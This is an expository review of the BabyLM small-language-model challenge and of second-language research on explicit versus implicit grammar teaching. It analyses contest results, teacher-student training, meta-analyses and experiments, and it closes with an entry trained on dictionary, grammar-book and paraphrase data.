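One of the two human-likeness tests compares the order in which the model and children learn words. A correlation that is not statistically significant counts as zero, while a significant negative one lowers the model's score. This rule can change the total a good deal. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives an example from the Strict track, where the GPT-2 baseline scored −11.58 and a new model scored zero because its correlation was not significant. That difference alone changes the overall score by 1.3 points, more than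 the gap between the best and eighth-best Strict-Small entries from other teams.

The same paper's two Strict-Small models ranked 53rd and 60th of 127 on the leaderboard at the time, with 38.16 and 37.91 points. The GPT-2 baseline scored 37.38, so the middle entry beat it by about half a point at most. The model that ranked 53rd overall came eighth on the grammar test BLiMP, with 72.3% against 65.2% for GPT-2. On one test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing scores 37.5, the leading entries scored between 36 and 41.

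Models with changes to their architecture and training objective again scored higher on grammar. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.7% on BLiMP for the organisers' GPT-BERT baseline, which has 31 million parameters, and 71.2% for its own 12-million-parameter model. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored lower than both.

### What the regression can show

Besides picking winners, Hu and colleagues analysed all 64 models from 2024 together. They recorded which kinds of method each model used and fitted a regression to estimate the average difference in score between models with and without a given method when the other methods are the same.

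| Method | Estimated difference in score |
|---|---|
| Creating a dataset | +4.8 |
| Changing the training objective | +4.5 |
| Curriculum learning | −3.6 |
| Building in a linguistic bias | −7.3 |

The estimate for curriculum learning has a p-value of 0.055. If curricula made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 18 times. This is suggestive evidence of harm and good evidence against a large benefit. A linguistic bias is an attempt to give the model something that linguists think people bring to learning a language, such as a preference for analysing sentences as nested phrases. Curriculum learning and linguistic biases, the two methods that draw most on ideas about children, have the two negative estimates.

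These figures reflect what kinds of team did well as much as what kinds of method work. A group that knows how to train a strong model may prefer to change the objective, while a group with little hardware may prefer to reorder the text, which takes almost no extra computation. The regression would then attribute the difference between the groups to their methods. Unequal computation is a likely source of this error, because in 2024 the models that used more computation also scored higher, and the rules set no limit on passes through the text. The 64 models also came from only 31 papers, so they are not 64 independent trials.

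Hu and colleagues also fitted no interactions between methods, so their model gives a curriculum the same effect on the score whatever the network. Schoenegger's experiments give reason to doubt that, since one reordering raised a RoBERTa model's score by 8.7 points and a Llama model's by 1.3. A curriculum might help the kind of model that learns badly from shuffled text and do nothing for a good one, and an average over both would hide this. The labels are also broad, and "curriculum learning" can cover anything from sorting sentences by length to letting a second model choose the next batch.

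The 2025 round partly addressed the problem with computation by capping the number of words a model could see. In the two text-only tracks, models trained with more computation no longer scored clearly higher. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, but the best results again came from new objectives and architectures. The advantage of those methods in 2024 therefore probably didn't come only from longer training. The evidence on dataset creation is weaker because the category covers very different changes, from adding children's stories to adding textbooks.

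### Pictures

Almost all of these methods train the model on text alone. Children also see things and talk to people, and the organisers have tried to bring both into the contest. Results with images have been disappointing so far. In 2024 no entry beat the organisers' models for text with images, and in 2025 the only such entry averaged 19.9, against 29.9 and 31.1 for the two baselines. Models that another team trained on images and text, described in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, beat earlier baselines but still scored lower than text-only models on tests of language alone.

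Charpentier and colleagues suspect that their own rules caused part of the trouble. For copyright reasons, they supplied the images as lists of numbers that another network had computed, which may be harder to train on than the pictures themselves.

### Learning by talking to a teacher model

In 2025 a new Interaction track let teams train a small student model with the help of a larger teacher model. The teacher could generate text, correct the student's output or score it. The student could generate no more than 100 million words.

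In the organisers' baseline, for example, the student has the architecture of GPT-2 and the teacher is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Training runs for 20 rounds, each on a different twentieth of the BabyLM corpus, cut into pieces of 512 tokens.

1. The student reads the first 256 tokens of a piece and writes a continuation.
2. The teacher revises that continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant to what came before.
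3. The student trains in the ordinary way on the opening followed by the corrected continuation, going through the round's material seven times.
4. In two further passes, the student trains to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

The last step uses a method called SimPO, which compares the average log probability per token that the student gives to the teacher's continuation and to its own. If d is the first average minus the second, the error is −log σ(2d − 1), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error is about 1.31 when the two averages are equal (d = 0). It falls to 0.69 when the teacher's tokens are on average 1.65 times as probable as the student's (d = 0.5), and to 0.31 when they are 2.7 times as probable (d = 1). Training therefore raises the probability of the teacher's correction and lowers that of what the student wrote.

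This closely resembles the reformulations that children hear. It also provides negative evidence, because the student learns that a particular string it produced is worse than the alternative.

The resemblance has limits. At the start of training a student produces near-gibberish, and a teacher that has to make it coherent must in effect write the passage itself. Any gain could then come mostly from training on Llama's prose, and little from the student's own attempts. The student also cannot use an explanation as soon as it is given, so a correction helps only by changing its parameters. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that models of this size do not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a contest model is trained on.

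In BLM, the winner of the track, the student completes a story and a Llama teacher marks the completion for coherence, readability and creativity. Reinforcement learning then makes completions with high marks more probable and those with low marks less probable. A mark carries far less information than a rewritten sentence, because it can show that a story was poor but not which word made it poor.

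CLASS-IT, by Luca Capone, Alessandro Bondielli and Alessandro Lenci, uses instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on requests paired with suitable responses. Despite the name, this is not explicit instruction about language, because the examples show how to answer a question and don't state rules of grammar. Capone and colleagues used conversations and question-answering data. They found small gains on tasks for which the model gets extra training, but these did not carry over consistently to tests without that extra training.

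The table compares these models with ordinary pretraining in the 100-million-word Strict track.

| Model | Training | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary pretraining | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mixture | Ordinary pretraining | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
| Organisers' baseline | Corrections and preferences | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| BLM | Marks for stories | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
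| CLASS-IT | Instruction tuning | 20.4 | 52.9 | 36.6 |

The most informative comparison is between GPT-2 and the organisers' interactive baseline, because they share an architecture. Interaction raised human-likeness by 3.3 points and lowered the language score by 1.3. Interaction has the higher average only because the two scores are weighted equally. With the 2026 weights, seven to two in favour of language, BLM and GPT-2 would tie at 46.9. BLM's lead of 0.3 over the organisers' baseline is too small to show whether marks or corrections work better. GPT-BERT, which had no teacher, is well ahead of all three. Interaction was the only 2025 track in which more computation was associated with higher scores.

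The organisers closed the separate interaction track in 2026. Choshen and colleagues say that it had too few entries and that no interactive model outperformed the models in the Strict track, and they give the same two reasons for ending the track for pictures. Both reasons are debatable for interaction. The track drew ten models from four teams, while Strict drew seven from four. BLM averaged 37.6, higher than the two Strict winners at 36.6 and 35.5, though a workshop model called BLaLM reached 39.0 in Strict and Simple Diffusion did better than BLM on language tasks. Teams may still use a teacher in the remaining tracks, where their models now compete directly with ordinary pretraining. The organisers have also added their correction baseline to those tracks.

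Work outside the contest's rankings gives more reason to think that interaction helps in some way. In *Babysit a Language Model From Scratch* (2024), Ziqiao Ma, Zekun Wang and Joyce Chai trained student models by "trials and demonstrations". The student attempts a continuation, the teacher demonstrates its own, and the student earns a reward based on how good its language is for its stage of training. Students learned words faster this way than by ordinary training, and both the trials and the demonstrations mattered. Students also learned words faster when they used them more in their trials. This looks like an effect of practice, although a student may use a word more because the word was already easy for it to learn. The study measured how quickly the models learned words, so it leaves open whether their grammar would improve too.

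At the 2025 workshop, Suchir Salhan and colleagues presented ContingentChat, a paper on contingent replies in conversation. A reply is contingent if it responds to what the other speaker has just said, as a parent's replies to a toddler usually do. Salhan's team trained a small pretrained model further, using transcribed telephone conversations and a teacher model, and its replies became more grammatical and cohesive. The extra training improved the skill it targeted, but most of the contest's tests would not measure that improvement.

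Interaction also exposed a fault in the corpus. Student models trained only on the BabyLM text sometimes gave the teacher models abusive replies, which made longer exchanges hard to sustain. This was one of the reasons for the cleaned corpus of 2026.

### What a retrospective makes of the contest

Bazin and colleagues review the research programme from the standpoint of the philosophy of science. They compare nine studies, including the findings from the first three rounds of the contest, and ask what researchers can learn about how infants acquire syntax from models trained on child-sized amounts of text. They draw on the best entries and baselines from each round, along with several experiments from outside the contest.

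Bazin and colleagues conclude from the comparison that no model trained on up to 100 million words consistently matches people. The best model they find on BLiMP, GPT-BERT, scores 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with 88.6% for individual people. In 2023, Warstadt and colleagues expected models to close a gap of about the same size within a few years. The top Strict score that year was also 86%, though the test items may not have been identical. The gap looks larger across a wider range of tests. On rare patterns such as questions with relative clauses, the models that Bazin and colleagues review score close to chance.

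They also observe that ten times as much text adds fairly little. After 10 million words, models already do well on the patterns they will master, and they stay poor at the others even with more text. Masked models beat next-word models at the same size, although they are less plausible stand-ins for a child. Child-directed speech makes no consistent difference, and AMLM-Hard-Decay won its award in 2025 after training on text that contained none.

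Bazin and colleagues conclude from this that the contest neither refutes nor proves the argument that children need innate, language-specific constraints. They also argue that if these models worked as infants do, reproducing an infant's conditions, even roughly, should change how well they learn. It hardly does, so they think models and infants learn by different computations.

The inference from "no effect" to "different computations" is less secure than the conclusion about innate grammar, because it assumes that transcripts reproduce an infant's conditions well enough for their effect to show. Transcripts leave out what the child sees, such as a cup on the table, and how the parent responds, and these may be what makes speech to children useful. Bazin and colleagues similarly suggest that children may respond to features a model cannot capture, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.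 If so, the lack of effect is due to the data as well as the learner.

Their method has weaknesses that they partly acknowledge. They ran no experiments, and the scores they compare come from different evaluation software. They chose the best models, so architecture, text and length of training all change together from one study to the next. They also left out the work on data ordering and covered only syntax, so the retrospective omits the vocabulary gains that Ma and colleagues found.

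At least one detail in Bazin and colleagues' account also conflicts with its source. They write that the Strict-Small winner of 2023 preferred surface rules to grammatical ones on the Mixed Signals test, but the contest's results give that model a score of 0.29, and any score above zero indicates a preference for grammar. They also put the input of a five-year-old at about 50 million words, roughly double the 23 million that the Denver recordings imply, so a model that needs 100 million words may be further behind the child than their comparison suggests.

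## Experiments on teaching people a second language explicitly

Most BabyLM entries leave the model to work out grammar from examples. The proposal to teach the model rules comes from language classrooms, so it matters whether rules help people. Learners who get rules usually score higher on grammar tests than learners who get only examples, but their lead shrinks or disappears when they have to write or speak freely.

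### Whether a rule can become a skill

Many learners can state the rule that English verbs take *-s* after *he*, *she* or *it* but still say *she run*. They have explicit knowledge of the rule but not the implicit knowledge that fluent speakers use without thinking. Teaching can clearly produce explicit knowledge, and researchers disagree about whether explicit knowledge helps people develop implicit knowledge.

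Stephen Krashen, a linguist whose ideas influenced language teaching in the 1970s and 1980s, distinguished between *acquiring* a language subconsciously, by understanding messages in it, and *learning* about it consciously, by studying its rules. He argued that learned knowledge never becomes acquired knowledge. People can use a learned rule only as a "monitor", to check a sentence that their acquired knowledge has already produced. Checking takes time, so the rule might help someone editing a letter but not someone ordering lunch. Krashen therefore wanted teachers to concentrate on giving students language they could understand. Critics replied that students who get plenty of such input often become fluent but keep making grammatical errors.

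Robert DeKeyser, who studies second-language learning, holds that explicit knowledge can lead to implicit knowledge through extensive practice. A student may at first recall the rule for *-s* before every verb and later add the ending without thinking, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about each step. Roehr-Brackin writes in *Explicit and implicit knowledge and learning of an additional language* that, on this view, students need not forget the rule as the skill grows.

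The psychologist Nick Ellis and others take a position in between. They think a rule never becomes a skill, but that knowing it helps learners notice features of the language. In *yesterday I walked home*, for example, *yesterday* already shows that the event is past, so a learner can understand the sentence without noticing *-ed*. A learner who knows the rule is more likely to notice the ending. Learners can also use a rule to build their own sentences, which give them more examples to learn from implicitly.

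If Krashen is right, teaching rules should raise scores on tests that leave time to think, but it should do little for spontaneous speech. The other two positions predict gains in both, at least after enough practice.

### The average effect of teaching rules

In 2000 John Norris and Lourdes Ortega combined the results of 49 studies published between 1980 and 1998. They expressed each result as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1 means the average student in the taught group scores higher than about 84% of the comparison group.

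Explicit teaching, in which students heard a rule or looked for one, had an average effect of 1.13. Implicit teaching, which drew attention to the forms without any rule, had an average effect of 0.54. The average student would score higher than about 87% of the comparison group after explicit teaching and 71% after implicit teaching. The comparison groups either met the forms only in the tests or had some exposure to them without special attention. In the 22 studies that tested students again later, the average effect of all kinds of teaching fell only from 1.24 to 1.02. But 68% of the treatments lasted less than two hours, so these results mostly describe short lessons on a few points of grammar.

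Later meta-analyses mostly agree that explicit teaching works better than implicit teaching, but they differ on how much. Krashen had claimed that conscious learning works only for simple rules. Nina Spada and Yasuyo Tomita (2010) tested this claim with 41 studies of English grammar in *Interactions Between Type of Instruction and Type of Language Feature*. They counted a form as complex if learners had to apply several criteria to get it right, and found larger effects for explicit teaching with both simple and complex forms. *Implicit and explicit instruction in L2 learning*, by Goo, Granena and colleagues, combined 34 studies that each compared explicit with implicit teaching, which is a fairer design, and also found that explicit teaching worked better. Eleven of those studies are also in Norris and Ortega's set, so the two results are not independent.

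Other reviews found a smaller gap between explicit and implicit teaching. *Meta-analysis as an emerging trend to scrutinize the effectiveness of L2 pragmatics* describes an analysis of 13 studies on teaching people to use a language appropriately, for example when making requests. Explicit teaching had an effect size of 0.70 and implicit teaching 0.44. *Thirty-five years of ISLA on form-focused instruction* covers 54 studies from 1980 to 2015, with 5,051 learners. The average effect size across all kinds of teaching was 1.06, and explicit and implicit teaching differed only slightly.

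These averages share several weaknesses. Shin, in *Another Look at Norris and Ortega (2000)*, found that for 23 of the 49 samples, the researchers did not report assigning students to groups at random. Nearly 90% of the samples had 30 students or fewer. Norris and Ortega also left out unpublished work, which probably inflates the averages because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. These problems don't necessarily favour explicit teaching, but differences between the lessons do. A typical explicit treatment combined a rule with practice, corrections and a review, while an implicit one might consist of a single kind of exposure. *Second Language Processing Shows Increased Native-Like Neural Responses* adds that explicit groups often got more input or more time. Part of the advantage credited to rules may therefore come from the other activities in the lessons or from the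 extra input and time.

### Tests that leave time to think

The most serious objection is that a student who has just learned a rule can apply it step by step in a multiple-choice test, whether or not it has changed how the student speaks. Norris and Ortega found that the effect of teaching, explicit and implicit combined, varied a good deal with the type of test.

| What students had to do | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
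|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an answer | 19 | 1.46 | 1.02 to 1.90 |
| Supply a particular form, such as a verb in a gap | 32 | 1.20 | 0.96 to 1.44 |
| Judge whether sentences are grammatical | 14 | 0.82 | 0.51 to 1.13 |
| Write or speak freely | 8 | 0.55 | −0.04 to 1.14 |

About 90% of the tests were of the first three types. Only eight studies used free writing or speech, and the confidence interval for their effect includes zero. *Implicit and explicit learning, knowledge and instruction* reports that implicit teaching had a slight advantage on these free tests. That fits Krashen's prediction, but eight studies are too few to settle the matter. Spada and Tomita concluded from their larger set that explicit teaching also improves spontaneous use.

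*A methodological synthesis and meta-analysis of judgment tasks* (2020) reports that people score 1.35 standard deviations higher on grammaticality judgements without a time limit than with one. Researchers have used timed judgements to measure implicit knowledge for this reason, but a learner who thinks quickly may still manage to recall a rule.

A 2020 experiment by Ryo Maie and DeKeyser illustrates how hard it is to measure implicit knowledge. They exposed 28 English speakers to sentences with fixed patterns in a partly artificial language, while 21 others got scrambled patterns. The first group was better at judging new sentences, and its members were sometimes right when they said they had relied on intuition, which suggests some implicit knowledge. Participants also pressed a button when they heard a particular word. Errors in a sentence should disrupt listening and slightly slow people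 who have implicit knowledge of the grammar, but the two groups did not differ. Roehr-Brackin concludes that it remains unclear which test, if any, measured implicit knowledge.

### Two years without the grammar pages

Free writing after years of lessons is a more realistic test than a gap-filling exercise after an hour. In *Long-term effects of explicit versus implicit instruction on EFL writing* (2021), Ke, Luo and colleagues studied 114 pupils aged 12 to 14 at a Dutch secondary school. All had the same English teachers, textbooks and number of lessons. The 55 who entered in 2014 got grammar explanations and drills. For the 59 who entered in 2015, the teachers tore the grammar pages out of the books, avoided explaining rules, and used exercises about meaning instead. After two years, each pupil had 50 minutes to write a letter about a holiday.

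Trained raters scored the letters from 1 to 5. The pupils with grammar lessons averaged 2.56 and those without averaged 2.76, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups' letters were also about equally complex and long.

The groups did make different mistakes with verbs. *I go to Spain last summer* uses the wrong tense, while *I goed to Spain* uses the right tense but forms it wrongly. The median pupil with grammar lessons made 1.92 mistakes per 100 words in choosing tenses and almost none in forming them. The median pupil without grammar lessons made almost none in choosing tenses and 0.57 in forming them. A plausible explanation is that drills usually name the tense and ask for the right form, so pupils practise forming tenses more than choosing them. Both groups made far more mistakes of other kinds, a little over nine per 100 words, which may be why the raters saw no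 overall difference.

The two groups came from different years. All the pupils were in the school's top stream, so the result may not apply to weaker students. Larger studies in the Netherlands had similar results. In the project from which Ke and colleagues took their letters, 241 pupils without grammar lessons developed more complex and more fluent English than 222 pupils who had them. A three-year study of French classes also found more complex writing among pupils who learned through stories, music and gestures instead of grammar explanations. Because that method differs from a traditional textbook in many ways, the result is weak evidence about the effect of teaching rules alone.

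*Effect of explicit and implicit instruction on free written response task performance* reports a similar result from a computer-based course, in which 81 learners of Dutch, aged 12 to 18, studied two grammatical structures with or without explicit teaching. Both groups improved equally in free writing. For one of the structures, explicit teaching helped some students and hindered others, depending on whether their first language had a similar structure.

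### Experiments with invented languages and with Welsh

Laboratory experiments can control what learners see. DeKeyser invented a language called Implexan for a 1995 study. Hawkins describes it in simplified form in *How Second Languages are Learned*. Implexan had 98 words, whose endings followed rules. The ending *-on* made a noun plural, *-in* went on a verb with a female subject, and *-us* went on the object. *Mari wostin peraktus* means "Mary is reading a book", and *Rober wost peraktus* means "Robert is reading a book".

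Thirteen adults studied Implexan from examples alone, in 20 sessions of 25 minutes. In every session they saw the same 124 photographs of simple actions, each with a sentence describing it. Now and then they were asked whether a sentence matched a picture, which kept their attention on meaning. Afterwards they wrote sentences for 44 photographs, 36 of them new. They were 89.5% accurate on photographs they had seen before. On new photographs they were 87.3% accurate when each word had appeared with the same ending in training, and 33.3% accurate when a word needed an ending they had never seen on it. DeKeyser estimated that guessing would give about 33%. After more than eight hours of training, they had memorised words with their endings but learned almost nothing about what the endings meant.

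Another group in DeKeyser's experiment learned the rules first and did much better on new combinations. They had no such advantage on endings that depended on loose resemblances between words instead of clear rules. The examples-only group also had little reason to generalise, because they saw 124 sentences 20 times each and could do well by memorising them. More varied sentences might have taught them more.

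In *Rules and instances in foreign language learning*, Nick Ellis (1993) tested whether rules and examples work better together. He taught 51 adults soft mutation, a part of Welsh grammar in which certain contexts change the first consonant of a word. For example, *mab* means "son", but "his son" is *ei fab o*. Participants saw a Welsh phrase on a computer and typed the English translation. If they were wrong, they saw the answer and tried again, and they repeated each phase until they completed it without a mistake.

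One group saw only phrases in random order. A second learned 16 words and then the letter changes as abstract rules, for instance that a word beginning with *d* in the phrase for "his" normally begins with *t*. A third learned each change together with two words that showed it. The second and third groups then saw the same random phrases as the first. Ellis gave a fourth group only random phrases, but as many passes through them as the rule groups had had, to check whether any advantage came from extra exposure.

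People who saw only random phrases learned to translate them quickly, but they were poor at judging new phrases under time pressure and could say little about the rules. Those who learned the rules in the abstract understood the language better, but often failed to apply rules they knew. The group that learned rules with examples was the slowest at first, but was the only one that could both state the rules and apply them quickly to new constructions. These results support DeKeyser, and Nick Ellis's own intermediate position, more than Krashen. However, the groups were small, and every phrase in the course concerned one point of grammar, which makes the pattern far easier to find than in ordinary Welsh.

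Telling people to look for a pattern does not always help them. In 2014 Amy Finn and colleagues played adults an invented language whose words belonged to categories that differed in sound. Some participants just listened, while others were told to try to learn the words, the categories or the order of the categories. Those who tried learned the words better than those who just listened, but they did worse at learning the categories, which were the part of the language most like grammar.

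Nobody told Finn's participants what the categories were, and that may be the important difference. Robinson (1996), in *Learning Simple and Complex Second Language Rules*, compared four groups, who either memorised English sentences, read them for meaning, searched them for rules, or were taught the rules. The taught group judged new sentences more accurately than all the others, including the group that had searched for rules. Searching works less well than being taught because learners may find the wrong rule or none.

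Examples alone can also teach something about word order. Patrick Rebuschat gave English speakers 120 sentences made of English words in German order, such as *Today plays Mary hockey*, and asked only whether they made sense. In a surprise test, participants accepted new sentences more often than chance when the order was one they had seen, but responded at random when the order was impossible. They had learned little about which orders the language ruled out, and a stated rule might teach this.

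### Older learners start faster

In 1978 Catherine Snow and Marian Hoefnagel-Höhle reported on English speakers who had moved to the Netherlands and were learning Dutch with little or no formal teaching. Teenagers and adults progressed fastest in the first months, and children aged three to five did worst on the tests. With so few lessons, the older learners cannot have been faster only because they made better use of explanations.

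The same holds in schools. In a long-running project in Barcelona, Carmen Muñoz and colleagues compared pupils who had started English at different ages after equal amounts of teaching, up to 726 hours. Those who had started at 11 generally outscored those who had started at 8. People who move to a new country young still tend to end up ahead, but they get far more exposure to the language than pupils do in class. A toddler who is awake 12 hours a day is awake for 726 hours in about two months.

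DeKeyser's 2000 study gives a hint about who benefits from explicit knowledge. DeKeyser tested the English grammar of 57 Hungarian speakers who had emigrated to the United States. Most of those who had arrived as adults scored well below those who had arrived as children. The few adult arrivals who did as well nearly all scored high on a separate test of the ability to analyse language. Among those who had arrived as children, this ability made little difference. This is probably because adults have to work out consciously some of what children pick up without trying.

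That reasoning suggests that rules help most when a learner is old enough to understand them and has too few examples to learn the language without them. However, Roehr-Brackin notes that most studies of explicit teaching involve teenagers and young adults at school or university, and that researchers have paid much less attention to children under 12. *How explicit and implicit test instructions affect performance* (2023) raises the possibility that older children do better on tests of implicit learning partly because they use conscious strategies during the test.

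### What learners already know

*Second Language Acquisition*, by Ionin and Montrul, describes a widely used theory in which learners of a second language start from the grammar of their first. Students with only a few hours of lessons a week depend heavily on what they already know.

Shan, Marghetis and Aguirre-Munoz, in *Does Explicit Analogical Reasoning Help Second Language Acquisition?* (2025), measured how much familiar-sounding words help learners. They used nine minutes of video to teach 100 American undergraduates one of two versions of a tiny invented language. The versions had the same word order and grammar, but in one the words for "not" and for the plural were *nat* and *iss*, which sound like the English *not* and *-s*, and in the other they were *plick* and *mut*. Students who learned the English-like version filled in missing words correctly 57% of the time, compared with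 18% for the others, and built new sentences correctly 31% of the time, compared with 8%. The two groups did not differ reliably in matching words to pictures or judging sentences.

Students who reported noticing the resemblance to English also did better, but this may be because better learners notice more. Shan and colleagues cite several studies in which telling learners to compare the new language with their own did not help. Only the sound of two words differed between the versions, so the benefit may come mostly from words that are easier to remember.

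Learners also know the words they need to follow a stated rule, such as *verb* and *subject*, or can at least understand an explanation of them. Ellis's participants typed every answer in English and already spoke 1.6 foreign languages on average, so they had probably met such explanations before they began learning Welsh.

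## An experiment that trained models on second-language teaching material

Ellis's participants could study the rules of Welsh because they already knew English, whereas a language model knows no language when pretraining begins. Lukas Edman, Lisa Bylinina, Faeze Ghorbanpour and Alexander Fraser nevertheless entered the 2024 BabyLM Challenge with models trained partly on the sort of material used in language courses: dictionary definitions, grammar books and paraphrased sentences. According to *Are BabyLMs Second Language Learners?*, the definitions did not help, the grammar books helped slightly on one test, and the paraphrases helped a great deal on another. The gain from paraphrases appears real, but it probably has little to do with second-language learning.

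### Why they stopped imitating children

Two of the four researchers had modeled training on how children learn a year earlier. In *Too Much Information*, Edman and Bylinina (2023) trained models on 10 million words and tried to make the start of training easier. Some models got short stretches of text before longer ones, others got simple text before complex text, and others got single letters before whole words.

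Edman and Bylinina sorted text by difficulty using the average of six measures, including sentence length, word rarity and the share of punctuation marks. A model trained on the easiest third of the text, then the easiest two thirds, then all of it, scored 76.4% on BLiMP. A model that began with the hardest third scored 76.0%, and one that got its text in no particular order scored 75.8%, so the order made almost no difference. The difficulty measure may partly explain this. The "easiest" sample they print is little more than the word *up* repeated, and the "hardest" contains stray code from a web page, so neither teaches a model much about English.

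Starting with letters raised the BLiMP score by 0.8 points in one setting and lowered it by 1.5 in another. Only shorter samples clearly helped. A RoBERTa model did best on BLiMP with samples of 32 tokens, and best on GLUE, whose test items are longer, with samples of 64. Scores fell substantially with longer samples. Training on 32 tokens and then on 128 worked better than training on 128 throughout, which loosely resembles a child's progress from short sentences to long ones. Keeping the samples short throughout still worked best on BLiMP.

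Edman and colleagues give three reasons for changing course in 2024. A transformer has little in common with a brain, and predicting hidden words has only loose parallels in child development. Most importantly for them, children hear language in conversation, often with the things it refers to in view, and a model in a text-only track has neither. They saw no reason to expect the best way to train a model to resemble how children learn language.

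A new rule that let teams bring their own text from 2024 also made the experiment possible. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) allowed a larger model to generate the text, since it is interesting to know what kind of text makes learning easier, however a team obtains that text.

### The training material

The definitions came from the English part of Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. Each entry gave a word, its part of speech, a definition and up to 13 example sentences. The definition of *the*, for instance, begins "used before a noun phrase". Many entries had no examples. For these, the team either asked GPT-3.5 to write three or used the entry unchanged.

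For grammar, they tried two kinds of text. The first was example sentences. The team listed the notions that grammar books for learners usually cover, such as the plural or the simple past, and had GPT-4o mini write 500 sentences for each, on subjects from accounting to theatre. GPT-4o mini then tagged some of the sentences, marking which of 50 notions each contained and the words where they appeared. One tagged sentence begins "The engineers proposed a new design for the bridge" and contrasts the engineers with the architects, who cared about how the bridge looked.

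Edman's team checked the 25 notions that GPT-4o mini listed for that sentence and marked seven as wrong. One was the object pronoun *it*, which does not occur in the sentence. Two more were kinds of ellipsis, the omission of words that the context supplies, as in *Ann drinks tea and Bob coffee*. The team accepted the other 18 as at least partly right, although one of them was *engineers* as a collective noun, a term for words such as *team*.

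The other grammar text came from six books. They include *A Practical English Grammar* and *Basic English Syntax with Exercises*, which explain rules, but also *Compelling Conversations*, a collection of discussion questions and quotations, and a reader of short stories with grammar notes. A good part of this text was therefore ordinary English rather than explanations of grammar. Even at 150,000 words each, the six books would fill less than a tenth of the 10-million-word limit.

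The rewordings came from an existing dataset. In *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch*, Zhang, Lan and He (2023) had ChatGPT write two new versions of each sentence in a set that other researchers had collected. One original sentence is *One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely*. In the paraphrase, "one person from our group" will do so "with great attention to detail". The other version keeps most of the wording but changes the meaning, so that each member of the group carries out the instructions *differently*. Researchers call such a sentence a hard negative, but it is grammatical, so it is not negative evidence in the sense that matters for child language.

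Zhang and colleagues made these triplets to teach a model to represent a sentence and its paraphrase by similar lists of numbers, and the hard negative by a dissimilar one. Edman's team instead trained their models to predict hidden words in all three sentences, as in any other text.

The fourth ingredient was ordinary text from the official BabyLM corpus, which the team compared to a language student's reading and conversation practice. For the "Half/Half" model, which mixed ordinary text with paraphrases, they list 145,000 words from Simple English Wikipedia, 254,000 from children's stories and 147,000 from telephone conversations. These total only 546,000 words, about 5% of the limit, which doesn't fit the model's name.

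Two of the figures are probably missing a digit. *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM* (Păpușoi and Nisioi, 2025) lists the same three sources in the official 10-million-word corpus at 1.5 million, 2.6 million and 0.1 million words. If the team used 1.45 million words of Wikipedia and 2.54 million words of stories, the ordinary text comes to 4.1 million words, or roughly half the total. The difference matters because paraphrases alone produced a much lower grammar score than the mixture did. Closing that gap with half a million words of ordinary text would be remarkable, but closing it with four million would be unsurprising.

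The three sources also leave out the transcripts of conversations with children and the film subtitles, which together make up about half of the official corpus, so the mixture contained no speech to children.

### How the models trained

All the models are versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT that handles a word's meaning and its position separately. They learned by predicting hidden words in samples of 64 tokens, with a vocabulary of 40,000 words and word pieces. Training made 50 passes through 10 million words of text, for a total of 500 million words, five times the limit that the contest introduced for this track in 2025.

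The team trained each model with two batch sizes, updating its parameters after every 64 samples in one run and after every 256 in the other. Neither size was consistently better, so they reported each model's higher score. Because every score is the better of two runs, differences of about a point between models may be due to chance.

In two further models, the main network learned to predict hidden words while also passing its internal numbers to a second network, a decoder, which the team discarded after training. In the dictionary version, the main network processed a sentence such as *Music makes me feel happy* with one word marked, and the decoder had to define that word. In the grammar version, the decoder had to answer whether the sentence contained a certain notion and, if so, in which words. The decoder's errors were also used to adjust the main network, so that it would learn to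 keep information about meaning or grammar.

### The scores

In the table, "mixture" is the model trained on ordinary text and paraphrases. All the scores come from the preprint. The EWoK scores are too high because of a fault in the scoring program, so the last column gives the average of the other three tests.

| Training | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | GLUE | EWoK | Published average | Average without EWoK |
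|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 74.2 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 69.8 |
| Mixture | 74.2 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| Paraphrases only | 65.5 | 60.3 | 76.6 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Mixture and grammar sentences | 74.7 | 63.3 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Mixture and grammar books | 75.4 | 61.1 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 70.4 |
| Mixture and Wiktionary | 72.9 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 65.8 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
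| Mixture, with grammar questions | 71.5 | 61.0 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Mixture, with definitions to write | 75.7 | 59.3 | 73.4 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

Replacing part of the ordinary text with paraphrases raised the GLUE score by 8.1 points, left the BLiMP score unchanged, and lowered the score on the BLiMP supplement, which covers questions and dialogue, by 2.5 points. Adding the grammar books to the mixture raised the BLiMP score by 1.2 points and lowered the other two. Adding Wiktionary lowered all three.

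In the abstract, the team names the paraphrase-only model as one of its two best, and it submitted that model to the contest. Yet the model has the lowest average in the table, below the model trained on ordinary text, with or without EWoK. It scored almost as high as the mixture on GLUE but 8.7 points lower on BLiMP. The case for paraphrases therefore depends on adding them to ordinary text.

The model trained on grammar sentences and the model with grammar questions have identical scores on GLUE and on EWoK, although their BLiMP scores differ by three points. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it may be another slip, with one pair of scores copied from the other.

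### The fault in the EWoK scores

In each EWoK comparison, the scoring program checks which of two alternatives the model gives a higher probability. If the probabilities are exactly equal, a fair program would pick one at random. The program used in 2024 always picked the first, which Păpușoi and Nisioi found amounts to counting every tie as correct.

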